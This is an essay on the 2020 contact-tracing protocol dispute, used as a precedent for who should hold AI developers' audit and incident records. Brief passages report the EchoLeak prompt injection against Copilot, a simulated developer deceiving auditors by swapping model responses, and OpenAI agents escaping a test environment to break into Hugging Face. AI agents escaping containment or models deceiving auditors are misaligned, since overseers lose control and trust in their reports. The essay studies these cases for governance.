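# The 2020 contact-tracing dispute as a precedent for who should hold sensitive AI audit and incident data

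## Two questions about who holds sensitive records

In the spring of 2020, governments, cryptographers and phone makers argued over the design of contact-tracing apps, which warn people that they have been near someone with Covid-19. One camp wanted a central server, usually run under a health authority, to determine who needed a warning. The other wanted each phone to do this for its owner, so that no authority would hold a list of who had met whom. Most of Europe and many US states adopted apps that did this on the phone, using software that Apple and Google had built into their operating systems.

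Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face a similar question. They keep system logs, test results and accounts of what has gone wrong, and regulators, auditors, researchers and people who have been harmed want to see parts of these records. Each record has a custodian, the person or body that holds it and so can read it, lose it, alter it or have to hand it over. Is the outcome of 2020 a sound precedent for choosing the custodians of AI developers' audit and incident records? If it is sound for only some of those records, which ones, and what should decide who holds the rest?

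### Contact tracing and the phone

Contact tracing is an old public health practice. Officials interview someone who has caught an infectious disease, look for the people that person may have infected, and ask them to take a test or stay at home. The philosopher Sharon (2020), in *Blind-sided by privacy?*, lists syphilis, measles, HIV and Ebola among the diseases it has helped to fight. In March 2020 it broke down in many countries. Cases were too numerous, the virus spread too fast, and many infectious people had no symptoms, according to Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*. (Most of that team had designed a leading phone-based system, so they write as a party to the dispute.)

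In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) studied 40 pairs of patients in which one had very probably infected the other, and fitted a model to the early epidemic in China. They estimated that between a third and a half of transmissions came from people who did not yet have symptoms. An official who waits for a patient to fall ill, get a result and recall a week of meetings will therefore reach many contacts after those contacts have infected others.

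An app could cut most of that delay and also reach contacts the patient can't name, such as a stranger on a train. The two designs of March and April 2020 both used Bluetooth, a short-range radio that phones already had. Each phone broadcast an ephemeral identifier, a short-lived, random-looking code, and stored the codes it received from nearby phones, along with the signal strength as a rough guide to distance. When a user tested positive, some machine had to compare codes and trigger the warnings, and the two designs gave that job to different machines.

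A contact-tracing app can record an encounter only if both people are running it, so in Ferretti and colleagues' model its effect depends on the square of the share of the population using it. At 60% uptake, the app can register at most about 36% of contacts. People had to be willing to install it, so what happened to their data mattered to epidemiologists as well as to privacy lawyers.

### The AI records at issue

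Most AI records are first held by the developer, the company that trains a model, or by a deployer, a company that builds the model into a product. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that regulations and standards usually make these companies responsible for monitoring their own systems. That monitoring produces the records, six types of which matter here.

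| Record | Whom or what it describes | Who holds it by default | Who wants to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User conversations | Users, and anyone they write about | Developer or deployer, until its retention period ends | Incident investigators; parties to lawsuits over chatbot harms |
| Agent transcripts | The agent's conduct, the person who set the task, and the outside systems it touched | Developer or deployer; sometimes the customer running the agent | Investigators; owners of affected systems; managers who answer for the agent's work |
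| Evaluation results | The model and, indirectly, the developer's safety work | Developer, or an evaluator it has let in | Auditors, regulators, customers |
| Findings that would help an attacker | A weakness, and everyone exposed to it | Whoever found it, and the company that must fix it | Makers of similar products; security researchers; attackers |
| Incident and near-miss reports | An event, the company involved and the people affected | The author, and any body that received a copy | Regulators, researchers, journalists, other developers |
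| Raw evidence behind the reports | All of these, unedited | Developer or deployer | Investigators and auditors who need to check a report |

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) treats the summaries, search queries and diagnostic results that a system makes from a user's input as that user's data too, on the ground that transforming information does not cut its link to the person. How long this data is kept depends on the developer's terms. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default, so the developer soon holds no record of some conversations.

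AI agents carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. An agent transcript records, step by step, the instructions an agent received, what it produced and which tools it used. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software vendor JFrog, describe a modern log as holding the prompts, the replies, every tool call with its arguments and results, and the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working through a problem. Ezell and colleagues would add the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, such as the filters that screen an agent's answers. One transcript can contain a customer's request, a third party's email and the developer's confidential instructions to the model, and the people concerned may want different things done with it.

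Evaluation results are the outcomes of tests of a model's abilities or behaviour, and the evidence behind them. Outside auditors ask for deeper access to models, and companies refuse or limit it, citing trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this an unresolved tug-of-war. In practice the developer decides how much access to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside evaluators could often only send a model questions and read its answers, and rarely if ever saw training data, chains of thought or the model's internal workings. An outsider's evaluation result may therefore rest on much less evidence than the developer's own.

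Some findings are dangerous to publish. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions that made Copilot give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the fault after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories describe what happened but omit the sensitive details of how and why the agent complied. Those details might well help someone attack a similar product, but investigators would need them to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

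An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke its limits, and is sent to someone outside the team concerned. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Definitions vary. Sidhu and colleagues found that policy bodies mostly count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes harm that nearly happened. They found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although older high-risk industries collect them routinely. Some laws now require reports of the most serious incidents to be sent to public authorities. The public databases depend largely on press coverage and voluntary submissions, so they seldom contain information a company would rather keep private.

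Developers are not always the first to know about an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A user or victim can be the first to know of an event even when the company holds nearly all the evidence.

That evidence is the last and bulkiest type of record. Ezell and colleagues suggest that a report include a redacted log while the developer keeps the complete one for investigators who ask. Sometimes even the complete log is not enough, because an investigator may have to run the episode again with the same model version and software environment to find out why an agent misbehaved. For a proprietary model, that requires going through the developer.

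### What a custodian can do, and what can befall it

The custodian of a record can read, alter or withhold it. A court, police force or regulator can compel the custodian to hand it over, and an intruder can steal it.

In 2020, people worried most about the power to read the records. Troncoso and colleagues explain that anyone with access to a central tracing server could connect a Bluetooth code to a lasting identity and infer who had met whom, when and for how long. This held even for people who never tested positive, provided they had been near someone who did. A related fear was function creep, the use of data for something other than its original purpose. AI companies also read their records, partly for safety. Automated classifiers screen conversations as they happen, and other monitors search stored logs for failures the classifiers missed. Removing names offers only limited protection,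 since Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised data.

Alteration includes both editing a record and adding false material to it. Someone who controlled a central tracing server could have told a healthy person that they had been exposed. Goyal and colleagues tested a version of this problem for AI audits by training 1,500 small models and simulating a developer who sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor's ability to detect the swap depended mainly on access to the model's internals, especially the layers closest to the input. Kainan and Hershman explain that a digital signature exposes any later edit to a log, but it cannot show that the log was complete or truthful when signed, and it does not stop anyone from deleting the whole file.

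The holder of a record can withhold it by deleting it, refusing or delaying access, redacting it, or letting its retention period run out. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed beforehand, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. These limits do not show that OpenAI hid anything important, but they meant that the company under investigation controlled what outsiders could learn.

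Whether a custodian can be forced to hand over records depends on local law and hardly at all on the custodian's intentions. Singapore ran a centralised app, and its police gained access to the associated databases for criminal investigations. Paper records were no safer. Troncoso and colleagues cite German police who used restaurants' contact lists to fight crime. With AI records, the same exposure can look like a benefit, because a regulator who orders a developer to produce its logs is also forcing a custodian to hand over records. Whether such an order is welcome depends on who makes it and why.

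A breach can expose records without any legal process. Thieves took personal data from the Dutch coronavirus track-and-trace programme, and agent transcripts may be more useful to a thief than a list of contacts, because passwords or access keys in them could open other systems. *Soei* (2026) examined raw agent logs from 45 sessions and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of them. Stricter matching found five distinct access tokens spread across 11 sessions, because agents repeat secrets in their own messages and paste them into commands. The logs cover five months of a single developer's work, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

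### Storage, computation and control

The choice between "centralised" and "decentralised" conflates three questions: where the data are stored, where the computation happens, and who controls the rules. Writers differ in which question they use the words for. Troncoso and colleagues classify tracing systems by where risk is calculated. In a centralised design, a server issues the ephemeral identifiers and works out who has been near an infected user. In a decentralised design, each phone makes its own identifiers and works out its own exposure, while a server only passes on data from people who tested positive. Sharon first describes where the data are stored, in a central database or on individual phones, and then how they are matched.

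Engineers who write internet standards have faced the same ambiguity. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* defines centralisation as a state in which one entity, or a small group, can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from some function of the internet. By that definition, a system can run on thousands of machines and still be centralised. In a 2017 essay reposted by FEE as *what does decentralization really mean*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also distinguishes the number of computers in a system from the number of people or organisations that control them.

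The Exposure Notification framework, which Apple and Google supplied in 2020, kept encounter data and matching on the phone, but the two companies decided which apps could use it and how those apps could operate. Troncoso and colleagues, whose design the framework closely followed, concede this. Sharon objected in July 2020 that unelected firms were setting terms for elected governments, and that people who debated only privacy would miss this. According to Nottingham, efforts to decentralise a function often shift the concentration of power elsewhere, for example into the function's governance.

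For AI records, the three answers can differ in other ways. The researchers who looked into the Hugging Face breach worked on OpenAI's premises, and the company had the final say over what non-public information their report could contain. A regulator could leave both data and analysis with a developer but set the rules for how long the developer keeps transcripts, what it may redact and who may query them. An outside body could also store an encrypted copy that only the developer can open, which would protect the record against deletion.

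## March and April 2020: two designs for the same warning

In Singapore's tracing app, each phone stored a list of the phones it had been near, but only the health authority had the key to decipher the entries. Bay, Kek and colleagues (2020), in *BlueTrace*, called this a blend of decentralised logging and centralised tracing. The rival designs from European universities also kept encounters on phones and also needed a server. Vaudenay (2020), in *Centralized or Decentralized?*, complained that this overlap made the two labels utterly confusing to non-experts. He was a cryptographer at EPFL, the Swiss institute where much of the leading decentralised team also worked.

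Two differences between the designs mattered more than where the data was stored: who could link a broadcast code to a person, and whether a patient shared the codes her phone had received or the codes it had sent.

### Codes issued by a server

Singapore's Government Technology Agency built TraceTogether, the first national Bluetooth tracing app, and BlueTrace, the protocol behind it. Users registered with a phone number, which the server stored with a random user ID. The server made temporary identifiers by encrypting the user ID, a start time and an expiry time under a secret key. Bay and colleagues recommended that each identifier last 15 minutes. Phones fetched future identifiers in batches so they could keep broadcasting without an internet connection.

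When two phones came within range of each other, they exchanged codes, model names and a reading of signal strength. The model names were needed because popular phones differed in transmission power by as much as 30 decibels, a factor of 1,000, so the same reading could mean quite different distances. Each phone deleted its entries after 21 days.

If a user tested positive, an official asked her to upload this history and gave her an authorisation code, which stopped pranksters from reporting false cases. The server decrypted each temporary code in the upload, recovered the user IDs and checked that each encounter fell within the code's lifetime. It picked out close contacts by duration and signal strength. A human tracer interviewed the patient, adjusted the thresholds to fit what she remembered, and called the contacts.

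The human step was deliberate because a brief meeting in a room without fresh air may be riskier than a long one outdoors, and Bluetooth doesn't record whether people met indoors or how well ventilated the space was. Bay and colleagues accepted that automatic warnings would be more private and scale better, but they advised against relying on them where a country had enough competent tracers.

Two European designs, ROBERT and NTK, followed the same pattern, and their teams published the specifications on 18 and 19 April 2020. ROBERT came from the French research institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC, and NTK was a German design. In both, the server issued the codes and could turn any of them back into a lasting pseudonym. A patient uploaded the codes her phone had received from other phones. NTK, like BlueTrace, sent warnings to the people exposed, and Vaudenay notes that it stored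 their phone numbers to do so.

ROBERT was designed to give its server less information. Its rules barred the authority from storing identifying information alongside a pseudonym. The patient's phone sent each code separately through an anonymous channel, to keep the server from linking codes sent by the same patient. The server kept an exposure record for each pseudonym but did not contact anyone. Phones queried the server at regular intervals, and it returned a yes or no on whether the user was at risk. After a yes, it erased the user's data, and the user had to register again.

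*ROBERT* assumes that the authorities are "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the data they receive. A government that broke the protocol could record who registered each pseudonym. Much of the disagreement between the two camps was therefore about this assumption.

### Codes made by the phone

By contrast, *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) proposed DP-3T, a design meant to protect users' privacy even if someone compromised or seized the server. DP-3T still depended on the server to stay available and not to add or remove reports, so the server kept some power over who received a warning.

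In the cheapest of their three variants, a phone begins with a random secret seed, SK. Each day it replaces the seed by the rule

SK(t+1) = H(SK(t))

where t is the day and H is a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. To make the day's codes, the phone combines the seed with a fixed public label in a keyed function and stretches the result into a long pseudo-random string. With codes that last 15 minutes, it needs 96 a day. The codes are 16 bytes each, so the string is 1,536 bytes long. The phone cuts it into 96 pieces and broadcasts them in random order. Other phones store each code they hear, with the signal strength and the date.

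After a positive test, and with the health authority's permission, the patient's phone uploads the seed for the first day she was contagious, together with that date. The server sends both to every phone. Anyone can apply the rule to that seed to compute her codes from that day on, but nobody can reverse it to find her earlier codes. Each phone computes these codes and compares them with the ones it has stored. It counts a match only if it received the code on the day it was meant for and before the seed became public. It then scores the matches by duration and closeness, and warns its owner if the total exceeds the health authority's threshold.

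Once a seed is public, anyone could use it to compute the patient's future codes, so her phone must delete the seed and start again from a new random one. Anyone who recorded her codes from the contagious days can still link them to each other.

The unlinkable variant removes that link. The phone draws a new random seed for every 15-minute period and broadcasts the first 128 bits of the seed's hash as its code. Other phones hash that code together with the period's number and store the result, so a code that someone records and rebroadcasts later produces no match. Before uploading, the patient can leave out periods she doesn't want to disclose, such as Friday night. The server puts the hashed codes into a Cuckoo filter, a compact structure that lets a phone test whether an item is on a list without receiving the list. The filter can give false matches, but Troncoso and colleagues set it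 so that about one user in a million would get one over five years. A dishonest server might still group a patient's codes by when she uploaded them.

A hybrid variant generates a new seed every few hours. All three variants require the patient to upload seeds rather than the codes themselves, so she cannot claim a code her phone picked up from someone else's.

Apple and Google used the same basic structure in what became the Exposure Notification framework, but they changed its key design within weeks. In their first version, the *Contact Tracing Cryptography Specification* (2020), each phone kept one permanent 32-byte tracing key and derived a key for each day from it. On 23 April they dropped the permanent key. Under Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), the phone generates a new random 16-byte key every day. InfoQ (2020) reported that a unique key tied to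 a device had made advanced attacks possible for someone with direct access to the phone. With that key, the attacker could have derived the key for any day.

The phone makes each code by encrypting the number of the current ten-minute interval under a key derived from the daily key. A day has 144 intervals, but Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* has the phone change its code only about every 15 minutes. A phone checking for exposure therefore computes all 144 codes for each patient's day and looks for any it has received, allowing timing errors of up to two hours in either direction. The broadcast also carries encrypted data on transmission power, which other phones can decrypt only if the sender later tests positive and releases her key.

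Troncoso and colleagues described the framework's design as their hybrid variant with the window extended to a full day. They recommended a window of two or four hours, because a listener can link all the codes a patient sends within one window. But the operating system stored the codes a phone had heard and never showed them to the app or the user, a protection that an ordinary app could not provide.

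### Three phones and one positive test

Suppose Ana and Ben sit near each other on a train from 8:00 to 8:30 on Monday. Ben has lunch with Carl that day, and Ana and Carl never meet. Each phone broadcasts 96 codes a day. If the codes change on the quarter-hour, Ana's phone receives two of Ben's codes on the train, and Ben's phone receives two of hers. On Friday Ana tests positive, and her doctor judges that she has been contagious since Monday.

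Under BlueTrace, Ana's phone uploads the two codes it received from Ben, along with any from other people she met. The server decrypts Ben's codes, finds his user ID in both, and looks up his phone number. The authority now knows that Ana has the virus and that Ben spent half an hour near her on Monday morning. It learns nothing about Carl from this upload. If Ben later tests positive and uploads his own history, the authority can also learn about the lunch. Under ROBERT, the server would record that Ben's pseudonym had an exposure on Monday but, if the anonymous channel worked, not that Ana was the source.

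Under DP-3T's least demanding variant, Ana's phone uploads Monday's seed and the date. Ben's and Carl's phones download them and compute 5 × 96 = 480 codes. Ben's phone finds two matches for Monday, and Carl's finds none. The upload shows the server that somebody has tested positive. It may also reveal the internet address of Ana's phone, so Troncoso and colleagues advised operators not to log addresses. The server has no record of Ben, and the authority learns of his exposure only if he gets in touch.

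Ben's app tells him he was exposed but gives no name. If he has modified the app to record exact times, he can work out that it happened on the 8:00 train. If he always travels with the same passengers, he may be able to guess that it was Ana.

Protecting privacy this way requires every phone to download something about every patient. The size of the daily download is the number of new cases multiplied by the bytes needed for each. Troncoso and colleagues assumed five contagious days per patient and expected even large EU countries to stay below about 2,000 new cases a day. The table below gives the download size at 2,000 cases a day. The row for one key a day applies their method of counting to the window that Apple and Google chose.

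| Design | Data per patient | Daily download at 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for the whole period | 36 bytes | 0.07 MB |
| One random key a day | 5 × 16 = 80 bytes | 0.16 MB |
| One seed every four hours | 5 × 6 × 16 = 480 bytes | 0.96 MB |
| One seed every two hours | 5 × 12 × 16 = 960 bytes | 1.92 MB |
| Unlinkable, with a filter | 2,880 bytes | 5.76 MB |

The unlinkable variant requires a download 80 times as large as the smallest variant's, though less than 6 MB a day is hardly a burden on most phones. The expectation about case numbers was the weaker point. The download grows in direct proportion to cases. At 100,000 cases a day, the unlinkable variant would require 288 MB a day and the smallest only 3.6 MB.

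The next table shows what each party can learn. The eavesdropper is someone who records Bluetooth codes in one or more places and can also read whatever the server publishes.

| Design | Server | Patient | Contact | Eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueTrace, NTK | Whose code any code is; after a positive test, whom the patient met and when | Her own result | That he had an exposure, and anything a tracer tells him | Almost nothing, unless it obtains the server's key; then it can follow every user past its receivers |
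| ROBERT | Which pseudonym any code belongs to, and which pseudonyms are at risk; the patient's contacts if the anonymous channel fails | Her own result | Yes or no | As for BlueTrace, but with pseudonyms |
| DP-3T, cheapest variant | Patients' seeds, and perhaps internet addresses; nothing about contacts | Her own result | That he had an exposure; with a modified app, exactly when | Which codes came from patients, and which belong to the same patient over the whole contagious period |
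| DP-3T, unlinkable variant | Patients' codes, which it might group by upload time; nothing about contacts | Her own result | As for the cheapest variant | Which codes came from patients, but not which belong together |
| Exposure Notification framework | Patients' daily keys; nothing about contacts | Her own result | That he had an exposure; with his own receiver, exactly when | Which codes came from patients, and which belong to the same patient within one day |

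### Whose anonymity is at risk, and from whom

The first two rows of the table describe dangers to every user from the server, and the other three describe dangers to patients from their neighbours. Vaudenay based his comparison on this contrast. He argued that centralised systems put the anonymity of all users in high danger, especially from a malicious authority, while decentralised systems put the anonymity of diagnosed people in high danger from anyone. He declined to rank the two because he thought weighing these dangers against each other was subjective.

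Vaudenay's case against the centralised design starts with the familiar danger that whoever controls the server can link codes to people. A thief who published the server's secret key would give the same power to anyone who had recorded codes. The authority could limit the damage from a leak by changing the key regularly, and could protect the key with special hardware or split it among several machines. Vaudenay judged such an attack very hard to carry out and disastrous if it succeeded.

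He collected a longer list of smaller attacks against the decentralised design. A hotel could put a Bluetooth receiver at the check-in desk, store each guest's code beside the guest's name, and later compare the codes with the published list of patients' codes. It could then sell the result to an insurer. A camera with a receiver attached could link a patient's code to a video of her face, and somebody had already built a working demonstration. These attacks need little equipment, and nobody can detect them, because the attacker only listens and then downloads a public file.

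Vaudenay also argued that keeping data on the phone creates a new kind of evidence. In a centralised system, a phone erases each of its own codes after broadcasting it. In a decentralised one, it must keep the codes, or the keys that generate them, for about two weeks in case its owner tests positive. He imagined a sensor picking up a code during a burglary and the police then checking suspects' phones for a match. A phone's owner is also a custodian of data, and an employer, a jealous spouse or the police may find it easier to pressure her than to pressure a health ministry. Vaudenay thought a secure enclave could largely solve this problem. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed area of a processor designed so that the device's owner cannot read or change its contents.

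Vaudenay's least convincing argument concerns people's choices. He reasoned that users who worry about privacy would be more reluctant to install a centralised app than a decentralised one, but more reluctant to report a positive test in a decentralised system, where reporting means going public. People who would refuse a centralised app might therefore install a decentralised one and never report, so their use of it would not help warn others when they fell ill. He offered no data for this. The argument also depends on users understanding the attacks and feeling no pressure to report, and he thought the absence of pressure was an illusion.

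He wrote that centralised systems allow many countermeasures "by accounting and auditing", but he meant auditing only the server's users. Under either design, a snoop can try to learn whether someone is infected by running the app only while near that person and waiting to see whether it warns him. With a central server, unlike a published list, he needs a registered account to do this, and the operator can limit how many accounts he opens and how often each can query the server. ROBERT closed an account after one positive answer, so a snoop with n false accounts could identify at most n patients.

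None of this restrains the operator. Vaudenay said that the protections against an authority misusing its own key were mostly legal, and he relied on privacy regulators to supervise the authority. A central custodian can thus police everyone else's access to a record, but oversight of the custodian depends on an outsider with the power to inspect it. The same would be true of a public body that held AI developers' incident records.

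The DP-3T white paper of 25 May 2020 deals with many of the same attacks. Troncoso and colleagues answered first that any system that warns people reveals some information. A determined snoop can register many accounts, use each for a short time and note which one receives a warning. They conceded that in their own design the snoop needs only a modified app, and that centralised designs hide when and how often the snoop was near a patient. Vaudenay had already replied that such snooping may be inherent in contact tracing, but that a central server offers more ways to limit it.

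They also considered whom a snoop could identify as infected. Family and friends will usually hear of a diagnosis from the patient, and a snoop can't name a stranger he passes once. The people at risk are those he sees regularly, such as the passengers on his daily bus or the cashier at his supermarket. This reduces the risk from a lone snoop more than the risk from the hotel, which knows every guest's name. The team pointed out that organisations collecting such data would often break data protection or computer misuse law. Both camps therefore relied on the law to address abuse that their own cryptography could not prevent.

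Most of their technical remedies were meant for later. Phones could do the matching inside a secure enclave, which alone could decrypt the patients' seeds, but this required the cooperation of Apple, Google and the makers of Android phones. Another proposal split each code across many broadcasts, so that a listener needed a minimum number of pieces to reconstruct it. The team estimated that within five minutes, a phone within 5 metres would succeed more than 99.9% of the time, and an eavesdropper 16 metres away without special equipment less than 1% of the time. An efficient version would probably have needed changes to phones' Bluetooth chips. Vaudenay doubted that the pieces would be harder to collect for a spy with a good antenna than for an ordinary phone.

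Troncoso and colleagues objected that in BlueTrace, ROBERT and NTK, a patient could cause a false warning without broadcasting anything, by adding a victim's codes to her list just before uploading it. They also argued that ROBERT's anonymous uploads were ineffective and that its server could still reconstruct who had met whom. Vaudenay granted that a server powerful enough to watch the network might do this, but only for patients and the contacts they reported. He thought it an exaggeration to say that centralised systems revealed the social graph, the full map of who meets whom.

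Most of these technical claims are compatible. The two sides disagreed about whether to fear the neighbours, employers and businesses around a sick person or a government that might turn on its population. A country's history and its trust in its regulators matter more to that question than cryptography does.

### DESIRE and the search for a third way

Vaudenay hoped that some hybrid would avoid both dangers, and he surveyed several. In one group of hybrids, the patients' codes stay on the server, and each phone checks its own list against them by private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that finds what two lists have in common without disclosing the rest. For lists of about a thousand codes each, he estimated that one query would take around a minute of processor time. A national server would have to answer millions of these queries a day.

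*DESIRE* (Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues, 2020), written by members of the Inria team behind ROBERT, kept the central server but changed what it received. Each code in DESIRE identifies a meeting between two phones rather than either phone.

On the train, Ana's phone picks a secret number a and broadcasts g^a, where g is a public value that all phones share. Ben's phone picks b and broadcasts g^b. Each phone raises the value it receives to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at g^(ab). This is the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret in public. Someone who overhears both broadcasts cannot feasibly compute g^(ab). The phones hash this shared value into an encounter token that only the two of them have.

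They make two tokens from it by adding a "1" or a "2" before hashing. Ana's phone puts token 1 on the list it uses to check her risk and token 2 on the list it will upload if she tests positive. Ben's phone does the reverse. When Ana uploads token 2, it matches the token 2 in Ben's query, and the server can add half an hour to his exposure. Ana's own queries contain only token 1, so the server can't link them to her upload. Her phone sends the tokens one by one in random order, through a network that mixes them with other people's.

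The server then calculates a risk score and returns a 1 or a 0. Castelluccia and colleagues wanted to keep the scoring on the server for public health reasons. An authority that controls the score can change the formula at once as the epidemic develops, and it can limit warnings to what its testing centres can handle. They objected that in a decentralised system the authority does not even know how many people have been exposed. They acknowledged that the server could instead publish the patients' tokens and let phones do the scoring, which would make DESIRE much like DP-3T. They opposed this because contacts could then identify patients more easily and the authority would lose control over the number of warnings.

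DESIRE also splits control of the server's records between the server and users' phones. The server stores an entry for each user, encrypted with a key kept only on that user's phone. The phone sends the key with each query, and the server decrypts the entry, updates it, encrypts it again and erases the key. A thief who copied the database would get very little. Users still have to trust the operator to erase the keys, because it could defeat the arrangement by secretly keeping them.

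Some attacks are still possible. Castelluccia and colleagues concede that an authority could set up its own transmitters, form tokens with passing phones, and recognise those tokens when the phones sent their queries. With enough transmitters, it might identify some users. Someone who has met only one person can also tell from a single warning that this person is ill, although the server can limit how often he sends queries.

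Troncoso and colleagues accepted much of DESIRE's design. They wrote that if it were deployed in full, the server could not learn who had met whom, and a user's broadcasts would be as hard to trace as in their unlinkable variant. But they doubted that anyone could run the anonymous uploads it depended on. DESIRE also demanded more of the radio link, since its 32-byte values needed two Bluetooth packets. *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (2021) adds that the phones must keep their clocks synchronized and that an encounter counts only if each phone receives the other's messages. Unlike DESIRE, DP-3T can still warn Ben if his phone receives Ana's messages but hers misses his.

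## April to June 2020: how the dispute was decided

In early April 2020 the two camps still belonged to the same project, Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT), a German-led effort to build a toolkit that governments could turn into national apps. *How Google and Apple outflanked governments* (Scott, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reports that it drew on 130 experts from eight countries. The DP-3T team published its first paper within days of PEPP-PT's launch and offered its protocol as one of the toolkit's options. By the end of June the project had broken up, Germany and Britain had abandoned centralised designs, and France was the only large European country still using one.

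### Apple, Google and background Bluetooth

On Friday 10 April, Apple and Google announced that they would build support for contact tracing into their operating systems. Hoang (2023), who was advising the French government at the time, recalls in *StopCovid ou encore ?* that health authorities learned of this 30 minutes before the companies' press conference. European research teams were jointly developing an algorithm to estimate exposure from Bluetooth signals, and had asked the companies to help phones run it. The companies offered a replacement instead.

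The teams needed help because a tracing app has to broadcast and listen over Bluetooth all day, mostly while the phone is locked in a pocket or bag. iPhones normally blocked this. *Germany flips on smartphone contact tracing, backs Apple and Google* (Busvine and Rinke, 2020) explained that a centralised app would work properly only on an unlocked iPhone with the app open on the screen, which drained the battery. Two people with locked iPhones could sit together for an hour without either phone recording it. The Correspondent's *Coronavirus apps show governments can no longer do without Apple or Google* traces the restrictions to 2014, when advertisers had misused Bluetooth. Quartz reported in May 2020 that Android phones appeared to be unaffected, so Google seems to have been less strict and the veto was mostly Apple's.

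The companies agreed to lift the restrictions only for official apps that met their conditions. Such an app could not collect location data or send users' contacts to a central database. The framework also ruled out BlueTrace, ROBERT and NTK, which needed patients to upload the codes their phones had received, because it never gave apps access to those codes. A government could still publish a centralised app, but it would have only the same Bluetooth access as any other app.

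### The end of the common project

PEPP-PT began to lose members a week later. On 16 April Michael Veale, a digital rights lecturer at University College London who worked on DP-3T, called the project a Trojan horse and accused powerful actors within it of bad faith. Marcel Salathé, a Swiss epidemiologist, left on 17 April because he thought it was not open or transparent enough. The German research centre CISPA followed on 18 April. The Register's *Contact-tracing or contact sport?* noted that PEPP-PT had still not revealed much of its design.

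Its founder, the German entrepreneur Hans-Christian Boos, denied that he had dropped the decentralised option. He told reporters on 17 April that he still liked both DP-3T and a "semi-centralized" version, and that countries should be able to choose. *Controversy around privacy splits Europe’s push to build COVID-19 contact-tracing apps* (Meyer, 2020) reported the project's claim that seven governments had signed up and 40 more were waiting.

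The specifications of ROBERT and NTK came out that weekend. On Monday 20 April, about 300 scientists from more than 25 countries released the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020), dated 19 April. The statement did not mention PEPP-PT by name, but the signatories included Veale, Salathé and several other members of the DP-3T team, and it was clear that they meant PEPP-PT.

### What the health agencies wanted

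Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, explained ROBERT in *Contact tracing* (Sportisse, 2020), published on 18 April. Like the Inria researchers behind DESIRE, he argued that a health authority had to control the formula that decides who gets a warning. The authority could use anonymous statistics to adjust the formula and reduce false alarms. He did not think a private company should hold that power, however innovative it was.

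He also disputed that the decentralised design was more private. ROBERT's server stored no list of infected people, whereas a decentralised system sent the codes of everyone diagnosed to every phone. He thought people used the word "centralised" to suggest a state that wanted to track its citizens. He asked who was more likely to attack the system, a democratic state or a hacker with modest skills and doubtful ethics.

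The British case was more specific. Ian Levy, technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, described the app planned by NHSX, the health service's technology unit, in *High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (3 May 2020). Users could report symptoms without waiting for a test, which the government's epidemiological advisers thought could start isolation days earlier. But users could also report symptoms they didn't have. Levy imagined an attacker with a cheap computer and a decent antenna who collects codes from phones around a hospital, invents encounters with all of them and then declares himself ill. The hospital's staff would then receive instructions to isolate.

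A central server could catch some false reports. Reviewers could hold back an unusual wave of warnings. If too few of a person's contacts developed symptoms within a few days, the server could treat the original report as probably wrong and release the others from isolation. Levy saw no way to manage malicious reports in a decentralised system unless each warning depended on an authenticated test result, and waiting for that result would lose the days that symptom reporting was supposed to save. He wrote that he was not arguing for either model, though his list of a decentralised model's consequences for Britain contains only drawbacks and complications.

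This was a good argument for a country where tests were scarce and slow. It would weaken as testing improved, because a quick test removes most of the reason for acting on symptoms alone.

### What their opponents feared

The signatories of the joint statement were most afraid that a state, company or hacker would use the social graph to spy on people's offline lives. They wanted governments to reject "without further discussion" any system that allowed someone to reconstruct the graph. They expected mission creep, in which a system is gradually used for more than its original purpose, and warned that the prospect of surveillance would destroy public trust and drive away users.

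The signatories set out four principles. An app should serve only to contain Covid-19 and should be unable to collect more data than this required. Its protocols and code, including any parts that companies supplied, should be open to public analysis. Developers should build each feature in the most private way available, and any exception needed a justification and an end date. Use should be voluntary, and the operators should be able to switch everything off and delete the data after the crisis. The signatories did not want citizens' rights to depend on the operator being trustworthy.

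Veale gave Meyer an example of what an untrustworthy server could do. Because the server issued the identifiers, it could give members of a chosen group codes that the police would recognise but the members would not.

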